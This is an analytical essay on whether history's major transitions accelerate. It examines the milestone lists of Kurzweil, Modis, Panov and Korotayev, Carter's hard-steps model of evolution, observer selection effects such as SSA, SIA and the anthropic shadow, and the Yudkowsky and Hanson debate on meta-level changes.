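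He also points out that an exponential curve looks equally steep from any end point. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed but replied that the effects of exponential growth depend on the level it has reached. When the early Internet doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it doubled from 10 million to 20 million about ten years later, the consequences were far greater. This is a good answer for things people can count, such as nodes, but it doesn't support the milestone chart. Kurzweil again defended the chart only as evidence of past acceleration, and fading memory can produce the same appearance.

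### Thirteen lists and two curves

The data in Kurzweil's chart came mostly from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who thinks the singularity will not happen. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 302 dates from thirteen lists of major events. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a hostile review of Kurzweil's book, he complained that Kurzweil had counted an average of thirteen lists as another list to reach fifteen independent sources.

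Modis acknowledged the faults in his data. One list was his own, and he supplied the dates for another, which came undated from the biochemist Paul Boyer. He thought the other twelve lists had heavily influenced these two. Another source was an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class.

The only list with its own dates that ran from the Big Bang to the 20th century was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. One day on the calendar represents about 41 million years, and Sagan has fifteen events roughly 40 million years apart between 620 million and 41 million years ago. One second represents about 475 years, and his entries for the past 4,800 years are roughly 500 years apart. There is hardly any acceleration within either stretch, and it appears when the calendar switches from days to seconds. Modis noticed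 the problem and suspected that Sagan had gone slot by slot, reporting whatever happened in each.

To combine the lists, Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that get wider with age, choosing their sizes so that each held one cluster of dates. The clusters became 28 "canonical" milestones, and *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists them in a table. The milestones follow the one-over-age rule closely. Going back from 100 years ago to 10 billion, the eight tenfold bands contain 3, 3, 3, 4, 2, 3, 3 and 3 milestones. Dates scattered at random across the bands would rarely be spread so evenly. The widening buckets probably explain part of the regularity, because they merge ancient events that happened far apart while keeping recent ones separate.

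Modis then wanted to know how complexity had grown. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. This gives

added complexity = constant / time to the next milestone

"Complexity" here is therefore just the inverse of the gap between events. Nobody measured how complex a cell or a city is, so if memory affects the gaps, it affects the complexity values too.

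Modis fitted two curves to the result. In the exponential one, each gap is a little under half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. The logistic one begins almost identically, but added complexity peaks and then falls, so the gaps eventually lengthen. He gave the logistic curve a confidence level of 70 percent and the exponential 30 percent. Each percentage is how often errors of the assumed size would produce a fit at least that bad if the curve were correct, so the two figures are not the odds of one curve against the other. Both curves are acceptable by that standard. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's data could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. In 2006, Modis wrote that there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously.

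### Has there been a milestone since the Internet?

The forecasts were easier to tell apart. After the Internet, which Modis dated to 1995, the exponential curve predicted milestones in about 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic curve predicted none until about 2033. In an update to his study, Modis (2020) counted none of the exponential curve's three milestones and concluded that there was no need for a singularity.

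That verdict depends on the same kind of judgment that produced the lists. Smartphones, social media and gene editing all spread or appeared in those years. In his 2012 chapter, Modis mentions a woman who told him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the Internet. On her list, the milestone due in 2008 might have arrived on time. Modis doubted that people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. But when he revised his milestones in 2025, he dated the latest one to 2023 and included social media in it, along with AI and big data.

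Even if milestones were judged generously, the exponential curve would soon have failed. It also predicted milestones in 2020 and 2021, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year after that. We can learn little about the past from this failure, because the forecast would have failed whether the acceleration was real and had recently ended or had only ever been an effect of memory.

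In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) repeated the analysis with fourteen milestones, from the control of fire to AI. He used the lists by Sagan and Boyer, one he had made with a colleague, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists looked at his list and each suggested one or two additions. These sources are less independent than the original thirteen, since the scientists had seen his list and ChatGPT was trained on other people's writing.

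AI arrived ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and fifteen years later than the exponential one. The gaps between the last six milestones on the new list are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, so they are still shrinking, though less quickly than before. But Modis expects slower change from now on, with the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. The predicted slowdown comes from the curve he chose and has not yet appeared in the gaps.

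The comparison between AI and the Internet has the same problem. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, but in 2025 he expected it to add slightly more. By his definition, this compares the 28 years from the Internet to AI with the 27 to 29 years he predicts from AI to the next milestone, so it provides no separate information about what AI does.

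His results also show a sign of the moving end point. In 2002, his curve put the peak of complexity around 1990. In the 2025 paper, the peak falls between the Internet and AI, around 2015 by simple interpolation. Over those 23 years, the peak moved forward by about 25 years. This is only one comparison, and adding AI to the list could hardly have moved the peak the other way, but the shift is what we would expect if people tend to see their own time as exceptional.

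Modis himself raised the objection about memory in his 2012 chapter, despite what he calls the vehement objections of the editor, and he answers it in the 2025 paper. He argues that people don't forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent to have been forgotten.

A list can accelerate even when no major event has been forgotten, because its author may divide recent history more finely. One of Modis's milestones combines the wheel, writing, bronze and the laws of Hammurabi, which span well over a thousand years. A historian in the distant future might combine the transistor, the Internet and AI in the same way. That would remove most of the recent acceleration, because on Modis's dates the combined milestone would fall around 1990, some 94 years after the previous one, which itself came after a gap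 of 127 years.

Modis (2026) is more cautious in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, calling the milestones a heuristic indicator rather than a precise measure and relying more on analogies from physics. When cream mixes with coffee, for example, the pattern is simple at first, complicated while the swirls last, and simple again once the two liquids are fully mixed. The analogy suggests that complexity can peak, but not that it is peaking now.

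### Two authors and one hyperbola

The best defense of the milestone lists comes from Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who studies long-term social change. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he replaced each gap in the list that Kurzweil took from Modis with its inverse, the number of milestones per year. The result fits a simple hyperbola:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

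He also showed that Kurzweil was wrong to call the pattern in the chart exponential.

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, had already used the same inversion in 2003 on his own list, which runs from the origin of life to the information revolution. Korotayev fitted the same kind of curve to Panov's list and got an end date of 2027. In both fits, the rate is almost exactly inversely proportional to the time remaining until the end date, and R², a measure of fit that cannot exceed 1, is about 0.999.

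Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, says he seriously doubted these calculations at first and disliked many of the milestones and their dates, but the agreement between the two lists persuaded him. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow. They used entirely different sources, and Panov had not read Modis's paper until Korotayev sent it to him in 2018. Their lists also differ a great deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven. Both include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the use of fire, but Panov dates the use of fire to 650,000 years ago and Modis to 325,000. Only Modis includes flowering plants and the first orangutan.

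This makes it very unlikely that one author copied the other, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. Both looked back from about the year 2000, as members of the same species, on a fossil and written record that gets thinner with age. If history really went through a series of great jumps, two careful observers should find mostly the same ones. Two lists with different events but the same spacing are at least as likely if the spacing comes from the observers as if it comes from history.

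The shape of the curve doesn't help either, because the one-over-age rule predicts it. If each event is r times as old as the next, the gap after an event of age x is x × (1 − 1/r), and the rate is

r / (r − 1) × 1/x

In Schmidhuber's list, each event's distance from 2040 is double the next one's. This gives a rate of 2/x events per year at x years before 2040, which is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1 and almost the same as Korotayev's formula.

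A high R² is also easy to get with data like these. The rates on Modis's list differ by a factor of more than 100 million, so on a logarithmic scale even large errors are small relative to the overall rise. If 28 dates fell at random along a logarithmic timeline of that length, R² would typically be about 0.97. The actual fits are better, which shows that the milestones are unusually evenly spaced on that scale. Modis's buckets could account for this. Panov's list has no such obvious explanation, though someone choosing turning points may well avoid placing two close together or leaving a long gap.

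If memory were the only cause, one might expect the gaps to shrink to zero around 2000, when the lists were made, rather than in the late 2020s. But the exact end date depends mainly on the few milestones from the Industrial Revolution on. Moving it by 29 years changes its distance from the invention of writing by less than 1 percent, so the early milestones barely affect it. Modis added his own list partly because the other authors neglected the 20th century, and people are often slow to recognize recent events as historic. Leaving out recent events would push the end date later.

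Korotayev expects the pace of global evolution to slow in the long run, as population growth has since the early 1970s, rather than reach a singularity in 2029. He also reports that the early universe followed the same formula in reverse, with major changes becoming rarer in proportion to the time since the Big Bang, and he sees this as a deep symmetry. A more ordinary explanation is that the universe passed through successive temperature thresholds as it cooled, at times spread over many powers of ten. Any events spread evenly over powers of ten fit this formula, so the fit alone cannot identify the cause.

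### Dates and measured rates

Fading memory undermines lists of dates, but not measured growth rates. An estimate of the world's population in 1500 may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on how many events from that year people find memorable. The hyperbola that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted in 1960 to population data also differs from a remembered list, because it goes to infinity in 2026, 66 years ahead, rather than in their own time.

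Hanson defines his farming and industrial eras by how fast population and output grew, so they have the same protection, as far as the old population figures can be trusted. Kurzweil's forecasts for AI rely heavily on the price and power of computers, which he can plot on an ordinary time axis. Those trends may level off, as Modis expects, but selective memory of the past can't explain them.

Yudkowsky's list is more vulnerable to this objection because few of its transitions have a measured speed, though his argument depends more on causes than on dates. Physical evidence answers the objection in part, since forgetting cannot explain why rocks two billion years old contain no trees or bones. But microbes of that age may have gone through many chemical changes as important as the later changes in body shape, and most of those chemical changes would have left too little evidence to be listed.

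## What can be learned from transitions without which no one would be here to ask?

Memory can't distort a measured growth rate or the age of a rock, but all such measurements come from a planet where observers evolved. This causes two distortions that are easy to confuse, and a more thorough search would remove only one of them.

Survivorship bias comes from leaving out the failures. The usual lists of transitions follow a single line of descent, from the first replicator to industrial humans. They omit the bacteria that have stayed single-celled for more than three billion years, and any planets where no replicator ever formed. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues recount in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021) that the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that only humans, of roughly 50 billion species on Earth, evolved intelligence. Carl Sagan replied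 that even if each route to intelligence is unlikely, there could be enough routes to make it likely that some species would evolve it. A trend among human ancestors need not hold for life in general. Researchers can correct this bias by studying lineages that stalled, and perhaps one day by counting lifeless planets.

An observation selection effect is harder to remove, because observers always find that the transitions they needed took place in time, whether such transitions happen on nearly every habitable planet or on one in a trillion trillion. Fossils from our own past can't show a necessary transition failing for good, but they can show when the transitions happened. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found a way to learn something from that timing.

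### Why people appeared so late

Carter started from a coincidence. The Earth was nearly 5 billion years old when people appeared, and astronomers expected the Sun to burn for about 10 billion years. The two figures differ by only a factor of two, though nuclear fusion in the Sun and evolution on a planet have no obvious connection.

Mills and colleagues explain that Carter compared the Sun's lifetime with the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if nothing cut it short. If that average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, people should have appeared while the Earth was young. If it were about the same, two unrelated processes would happen to take about the same time, which Carter thought unlikely without separate evidence. The remaining possibility was that the average is much longer than the Sun's lifetime, in which case most planets like the Earth would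 never produce observers. On the few that did, observers would have to appear before the planet became uninhabitable, and they would usually appear late.

The late arrival of intelligent life is therefore evidence that such life is rare, provided that nothing else delayed evolution. Critics have since challenged that assumption.

### Where hard steps should fall

Carter then asked how many hard steps evolution needed. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in several hundred throws of a die but unlikely in a dozen.

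Suppose that n hard steps must happen in a fixed order within a window of T years. Once the step before it has happened, each step has its own small, constant chance per year: λ₁ for the first, λ₂ for the second and so on. The probability that the steps fall at n particular times, each within a short interval dt, is very nearly

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × dtⁿ

An exact formula would also include, for each step, the chance that it did not happen sooner. When the average wait is far longer than T, that chance is close to 1 and can be left out. What remains doesn't depend on the times, so every set of dates in the right order is equally likely. We would get the same pattern by scattering n points at random along a timeline of length T and numbering them from left to right.

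The points cut the timeline into n + 1 pieces. Nothing distinguishes one piece from another, so each has the same average length:

T / (n + 1)

The time left between the final step and the end of the window is, on average, as long as each gap between steps. The λs affect the chance that a planet gets through all the steps, but they cancel out of the dates, so even exact dates would not show which step was hardest.

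Hanson illustrated this in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), in a passage that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom quote in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In successful attempts, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the other three take between 12 and 15 minutes each, even though their usual times range from 1 to 100 hours. Even if the hardest lock normally took a million years, we couldn't tell it apart from the other two by its time in a successful attempt. Hanson later reported in *New Hard Steps Results*, on Overcoming Bias, that the mathematician David Aldous had extended the result to branching histories, where several possible next steps compete.

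For the Earth, T is about 5.5 billion years, because the brightening Sun will probably end complex life in around another billion. With five hard steps, the average gap is 5.5 / 6, or a little over 0.9 billion years. The table compares the model's dates with the five steps that researchers have proposed most often:

| Step | Average date in the model (billion years ago) | Typical scatter (billion years) | Usual candidate | Evidence for the candidate (billion years ago) |
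|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | Origin of life | At least 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.0 | Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | At least 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Eukaryotic cells | At least 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Animals | About 0.6 |
| 5 | About now | 0.8 | *Homo sapiens* | Now |

The candidates fit the model almost too well. Each lies within about 0.3 billion years of its average date, although the model's typical deviation is two or three times as large. The gaps between candidates are also unusually regular. If five hard steps fell at random, only 10 percent of successful histories would have a longest gap within three times the shortest, as ours does, and only 3 percent would have one within twice the shortest. This adds to the suspicion that analysts preferred evenly spaced candidates.

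The time Earth has left as a habitable planet limits how many hard steps there can have been. The chance that n of them would all be finished in the first 4.5 billion years of a 5.5-billion-year window is (4.5 / 5.5)ⁿ. This is 37 percent for five steps, 9 percent for twelve and about two in a billion for a hundred. In 1983, Carter expected the Earth to stay habitable for another 5 billion years and concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps. After climate models cut that time to about one billion years, he raised his estimate to between four and eight. His best fit was five, or six if life began on Mars. In *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (2008), Watson's best guess was four. According to the magazine Nautilus, he considered seven candidates, including chromosomes and the genetic code.

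### How improbable were the steps?

The dates can show that a step was not very easy, but they can't rule out that it was extremely hard. A date 4.5 billion years into a window of 5.5 billion is about 16 times as likely for a single step that is next to impossible as for one that takes a billion years on average. But it is almost exactly as likely for a step that takes a trillion years on average as for one that takes a trillion trillion.

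Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied this reasoning to up to four transitions: life, eukaryotes, sex and human intelligence. They assumed they didn't know even the order of magnitude of each transition's average wait, so they spread their initial probabilities evenly over powers of ten, from the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide up to ten billion billion years. Before they used any dates, this gave an 18 percent probability that a planet like the Earth has a better than 1 in 100 chance of producing intelligent life. Using the dates reduced that probability to 0.03 percent.

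Much of that result depends on the upper limit they chose. Since the dates fit any sufficiently long wait equally well, a higher limit adds weight to extreme rarity and a lower one removes it. With three transitions, the limit would have to fall to about 40 billion years before even 10 percent of the probability went to planets with a better than 1 in 10 chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call such a limit unrealistically small, but a biologist who expects to find an ordinary pathway for each transition might disagree. The calculation better supports the claim that the fossil record is compatible with extremely rare intelligence than the claim that intelligence is rare.

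Finding a second, independent origin of a transition would settle much more than finding an earlier fossil, because it would rule out extremely long waits for that transition. Multicellular life arose independently many times, which easily rules out such waits in its case.

The hard-steps model also leads to a prediction about other stars. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so four steps are more than a billion times as likely to be completed around a star that lasts 200 times as long. Red dwarfs, which are small, dim and very common, can last about a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable as the Earth, nearly all observers should live there. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes red dwarf planets less habitable by a factor of over 10,000, and researchers may be able to check this with climate models. Sandora (2019),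 in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, makes a similar comparison between universes with different physical constants. He finds that the hard-steps model would make our universe a very unlikely one to find ourselves in, but this counts against the model only for people who believe in the other universes.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why evolution should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues, who include specialists in the history of the Earth's surface, suggest one. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major innovation came once the planet had become suitable for it.

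Oxygen is the main example. The air contained almost none for the first half of the Earth's history. Complex cells need a little, and animals probably need more. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need between 53 and 59 percent of today's level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. The air has therefore had enough oxygen for humans for the last 9 percent of the Earth's history. Fires need even more oxygen, about 88 percent of today's level, so an industry that burns fuel could not have come much earlier either.

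Supporters of hard steps also rely on the fact that the candidates seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer several explanations that don't require the steps to be improbable. The first species to make an innovation may take all the available resources, leaving none for a second. The innovation may also change the planet so much that it couldn't originate again, as photosynthesis did by filling the air with oxygen. And the evidence of other origins may have disappeared. For instance, the ancestors of plants took in photosynthetic bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But a group of amoebas now seems to have done much the same about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three species in that group, and they wouldn't know about this second origin if the group had lived and died out a billion years earlier.

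Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias, accepting that any given transition could have waited for the environment. But he objected that this doesn't explain the even spacing, and especially the similarity between the gaps and the time the Earth has left. Without hard steps, he could see this only as a remarkable coincidence.

The spacing is weaker evidence than he suggests, since hard steps would usually be more uneven. His point about the remaining time is better. If oxygen determined when people could appear, we still need to know why it took most of the Earth's habitable lifetime to build up. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may build up faster or slower on other planets, depending on their mass and chemistry. If it builds up too slowly on most of them, observers will again find themselves on a lucky planet, late in its life, and the unlikely steps would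 be geological. Mills and colleagues accept this possibility and don't claim to have refuted Carter. They propose looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets, where it should be common if neither the evolution of life nor the buildup of oxygen requires hard steps.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which vertebrates could not colonize the land until oxygen rose, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates had colonized the land. This raised the estimated chance of intelligent life, but the probability that the chance was below one in a trillion was still over 60 percent. That figure, too, depends heavily on the upper limit for the waiting times.

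### The last two million years

Hard steps tend to be spread across the whole window, so Carter's selection effect can't explain the rapid series of transitions in human history. Suppose that industry was the last of five hard steps and happened now. The other four should then lie at random in the previous 4.5 billion years. Each has a 1 in 2,250 chance of falling within the last 2 million years. Since there are six ways to choose two steps out of four, the chance that two or more fall there is about

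6 × (1 / 2,250)² = 1.2 in a million

Human origins and farming both fall there. If one of the two must also fall within the last 10,000 years, as farming does, the chance is about 1 in 84 million. Human origins, farming and industry are therefore not three independent hard steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) likewise notes that transitions packed into a short period don't count as hard steps in Carter's model. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated 6 million years ago. If there are five hard steps in total and the last is happening now, the chance that another fell within that period is about half a percent.

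The simplest explanation is that the later transitions became easy once the earlier ones had happened. People who could talk and teach were able to develop farming, which in turn prepared the way for industry. Farming gives some independent support for this, because people in the Middle East, China and the Americas started it separately within several thousand years of each other, and a selection effect can guarantee only that a necessary transition happened once. But all these cases followed the end of the last ice age, so the climate may have mattered as much as anything people had learned. Industry began only once, in Britain, but it spread so fast that other regions had little time to invent it independently, so we can infer little from its single origin about how hard it was.

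This is evidence that transitions depend on one another, which falls well short of a law that must continue. Two transitions came quickly after human origins, and the next may be easy or hard. If it were a hard step like the ones in Carter's model, the typical wait would be hundreds of millions of years. Hanson thinks humanity is probably much less than a million years from spreading visibly through space, if it ever does, and concludes that no hard steps of this kind remain. He bases this conclusion on his expectations about the future, and the dates of past transitions don't show it.

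Selection can produce an acceleration in one special case. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a step. A planet then produces observers only if each stage gives way to the next before a catastrophe undoes it, so the more fragile a stage is, the shorter it will look to observers. If complex life is more fragile than simple life, the gaps between transitions will tend to shrink toward the present.

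This could account for some of the biological record, but it explains human history poorly. It could explain a farming era of about 10,000 years only if disasters that ended farming everywhere were expected roughly that often and survivors would find farming very hard to reinvent. Farming arose independently several times, which suggests that reinventing it would not be so hard. Shulman and Bostrom also considered such catastrophes, and thought that at plausible rates they would affect Carter's model much less than one might fear.

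### Is our existence evidence?

Everything so far has assumed that the existence of observers is no evidence of how easily they evolve. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom show how much depends on it when they examine an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The argument is that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. This fails if evolution produces such intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, because its success on Earth would then have depended on luck that engineers can't expect to share.

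Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should also take your own existence as a reason to favor hypotheses on which there are many observers.

Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms. Before you see its number, heads and tails are equally likely under SSA, but tails is 100 times as likely under SIA because it creates 100 times as many people. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. Everyone has such a room if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent do if it landed tails. This makes heads 100 times as likely as tails under SSA. Under SIA, it cancels the earlier advantage of tails, so the two are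 equally likely.

SSA and SIA differ in the same way over how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence is no evidence either way. Under SIA, worlds where intelligence evolves easily become far more probable because they contain far more people like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence made the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely as its rival, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that SIA also reverses their result, making fast transitions and common intelligence probable.

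SIA doesn't simply favor the easiest possible evolution, because if evolution were that easy, people would usually appear on younger planets, perhaps with alien neighbors. Under SIA, anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that we live in one. Many people would take that as a reason to reject SIA, but SSA has the problem that its answers can change depending on which group of observers is chosen.

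People who use SSA have to look for evidence that selection didn't guarantee. Octopuses are a good source, because humans could have evolved without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Its descendants evolved good memories and tool use several times, in octopuses, crows and elephants as well as in our own ancestors. So the evolution of clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

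This evidence has two gaps. The shared ancestor may itself have evolved only by rare luck, perhaps because of some feature of its nerve cells. Crow or octopus intelligence may also be unable to develop much further, in which case the step to human intelligence was hard after all. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while SSA gives perhaps moderate support. The performance of AI systems since 2012 is now much better evidence about what engineers can build. Neither SIA nor SSA predicts how fast change should be after the next transition.

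### Who studies growth?

A milder selection effect applies within human history. In Hanson's farming era, the economy doubled about every 909 years, so it grew by only about 5 percent in a 60-year lifetime. Bad harvests and wars would easily have hidden that growth. At today's rate of 3.1 percent a year, the economy grows sixfold in 60 years. People can hardly miss that, and rich societies can pay some of them to study it. Nearly everyone who has studied economic growth has therefore lived within about 250 years of the arrival of industry, a short period compared with 10,000 years of farming.

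People who live soon after a transition will all see a long, flat past followed by a steep recent rise. Population and output figures show that the rise is real. But its recency needs no special explanation and is not evidence that another rise is due. The very few scholars who lived in the middle of a long, slow era would have drawn a much flatter curve.

### Transitions that left no one to record them

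Some transitions may also kill everyone who might have studied them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate how often catastrophes destroy observers. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark gave an extreme example in an earlier paper. If intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to appear, they wrote, the Earth's survival for that long doesn't let us confidently reject the idea that disasters typically sterilize a region of space every 1,000 years. By the same reasoning, a list of transitions that humanity's ancestors survived can't show that transitions are safe.

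The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that among long-lasting worlds, the true rate of dangerous events is probably higher than the one their inhabitants observe. But he argues that lasting so long is itself evidence of a low rate, and that the two effects cancel out. An observer with a long record should therefore trust the observed frequency, as we would after tossing a coin many times.

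The disagreement can be illustrated with two hypotheses, one that transitions are harmless and the other that each has an even chance of destroying everyone. Five safe transitions are certain on the first hypothesis and have a 1 in 32 chance on the second. Thomas would count them as evidence of 32 to 1 that transitions are harmless. A believer in the anthropic shadow would leave the odds unchanged, because anyone able to ask must have survived all five.

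Thomas uses an example about diet to show why ordinary survivorship bias may be a misleading comparison. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but this is almost no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he would have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

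It is hard to say whether the Earth is more like the people chosen in old age or the people chosen in youth. Its survival is informative if we start with this particular planet and ask whether it would survive, but not if there are very many planets and we are bound to find ourselves on a survivor. This is close to the disagreement between SIA and SSA, so to be consistent, someone who counts our survival as evidence that catastrophes are rare should explain why our existence isn't also evidence that the steps leading to us were easy.

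The anthropic shadow may be limited even if it is real. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the idea but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could set it off.

In judging how safe transitions are, the small number of cases matters at least as much as the anthropic shadow. Suppose we start by treating every possible death rate as equally likely, and follow Thomas in counting survival as evidence. After five safe transitions, the next one still has a 1 in 7 chance of being fatal. If we count only farming and industry, because no people existed to be endangered by the earlier transitions, the chance is 1 in 4.

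## Does a shared mechanism make up for having so few cases?

A good theory can make a forecast trustworthy even without any past cases. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team tested a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Nobody had started a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before, but Fermi had calculated that a pile of 57 layers could sustain one. Such a reaction grows if each splitting atom causes more than one other to split, on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Fermi's pile reached an average of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Someone who knew only how the first 56 layers had behaved would have had no reason to expect anything new from the 57th.

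Yudkowsky tells this story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* to show how a regular process can suddenly take off. Fermi could rely on his calculation because physicists already understood neutrons and uranium, and because it gave a number he could check. One reader replied that neither side of the debate had anything comparable, because Hanson was drawing a rough line through several historical events and Yudkowsky had not yet produced a mathematical or physical model.

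### Slope, resources and efficiency

Yudkowsky has the outline of a theory. In *Life's Story Continues*, he divides the speed of an optimization process into three parts. Slope is how many better designs lie close to the current one, and how much better they are. Resources are whatever does the searching, such as computing power or the members of a species. Efficiency is how much searching the process gets out of those resources, and it depends on how the process works. Meta-level changes, which alter the process itself, mainly affect efficiency.

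He made one guess that is precise enough to test. Suppose a population is too small for every possible mutation to appear in each generation, and that large improvements are exponentially rarer than small ones. If the average improvement has size m, the best of N random ones has an expected size of about

m × (ln N + 0.58)

Evolution should therefore speed up with the logarithm of the population. The best improvement among a million candidates would be only 47 percent larger than the best among ten thousand. Yudkowsky said he was judging this by eye, that it would apply to only one mode of evolution, and that biologists could test it in a laboratory. In Kremer's model of human invention, by contrast, a hundred times as many people improve technology a hundred times as fast. Anyone proposing a theory of this kind needs to establish which rule applies before predicting how a larger population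 will affect the rate of improvement.

Yudkowsky then went through five events that Hanson had taken from the fossil record, and added DNA:

| Event | Billion years ago | What changed, in Yudkowsky's view | Meta-level change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Slope: chemicals keep the benefits of their own work | "A matter of taste" |
| DNA | Not on Hanson's list | Slope, and how much information a species can keep | Probably |
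| Thread-like bacteria | 3.5 | Nothing important | Dismissed |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.8 | Nothing important | Dismissed |
| Sex in eukaryotes | 1.1 | The cycle of selection itself | Yes, the model case |
| Multicellular animals | 0.6 | Slope: cells with the same genes can specialize | No |

DNA is the first change that is hard to classify as meta-level or not. It separated storing information from being a useful chemical, which opened up a huge range of new designs. Yudkowsky wondered whether any change that large should count as meta-level, and joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. If so, multicellular animals would qualify too, and "meta-level" would just mean a very large change in slope.

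Readers questioned other entries. One pointed out that mitochondria gave eukaryotes enough energy for much larger genomes, so Yudkowsky may have been wrong to dismiss them. Another mentioned the very high mutation rate in the venom genes of cone snails. If evolution controls that rate, that control is also a change to how evolution works, and nobody knows how many such changes there have been.

Yudkowsky thinks important meta-level changes are rare because evolution cannot plan ahead. A change that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations will disappear unless it also helps its carriers within the next few. This explanation is plausible, but it means he expects most of the historical record to reflect slope. Since he also accepts that slope alone can make progress accelerate, a speed-up fits his account whether or not a meta-level change came with it. A clear meta-level change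 that left evolution no faster would count more against his account, and he said he would be surprised to learn that sex had not sped evolution up.

### Hanson looks for the biggest jumps

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson had tried to get a firmer prediction out of Yudkowsky's first essay. He took it to imply that the largest speed-ups should come with new optimization processes, namely natural selection and human culture, and much smaller ones with changes to an existing process, such as cells, sex, writing and science. On this reading, object-level innovations should matter least.

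He found little support for this ranking in the fossil record. Perhaps two of the five main events, cells and sex, belonged to the middle group, and none to the top one. He thought the arrival of human culture was far less noticeable in the record than any of the five. Two commenters found that odd, one noting that many large North American animals disappeared at roughly the time people arrived, and the other that no earlier rocks contain pottery.

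Hanson admitted that the fossil record is too poor for a close match. The start of natural selection could hardly appear in it as a separate event, since the first replicators were molecules. Two out of five may also be better for Yudkowsky than it looks. Suppose the history of life contains a thousand important innovations, and five of them changed how evolution works. Five innovations picked at random would include two or more of these meta-level changes only about once in 5,000 tries. The numbers are invented, and people may call cells and sex meta-level partly because they are famous. But if meta-level changes are as rare as Yudkowsky says, the list fits the weaker claim that they tend to have larger effects. Hanson thought this was probably true, other things being equal.

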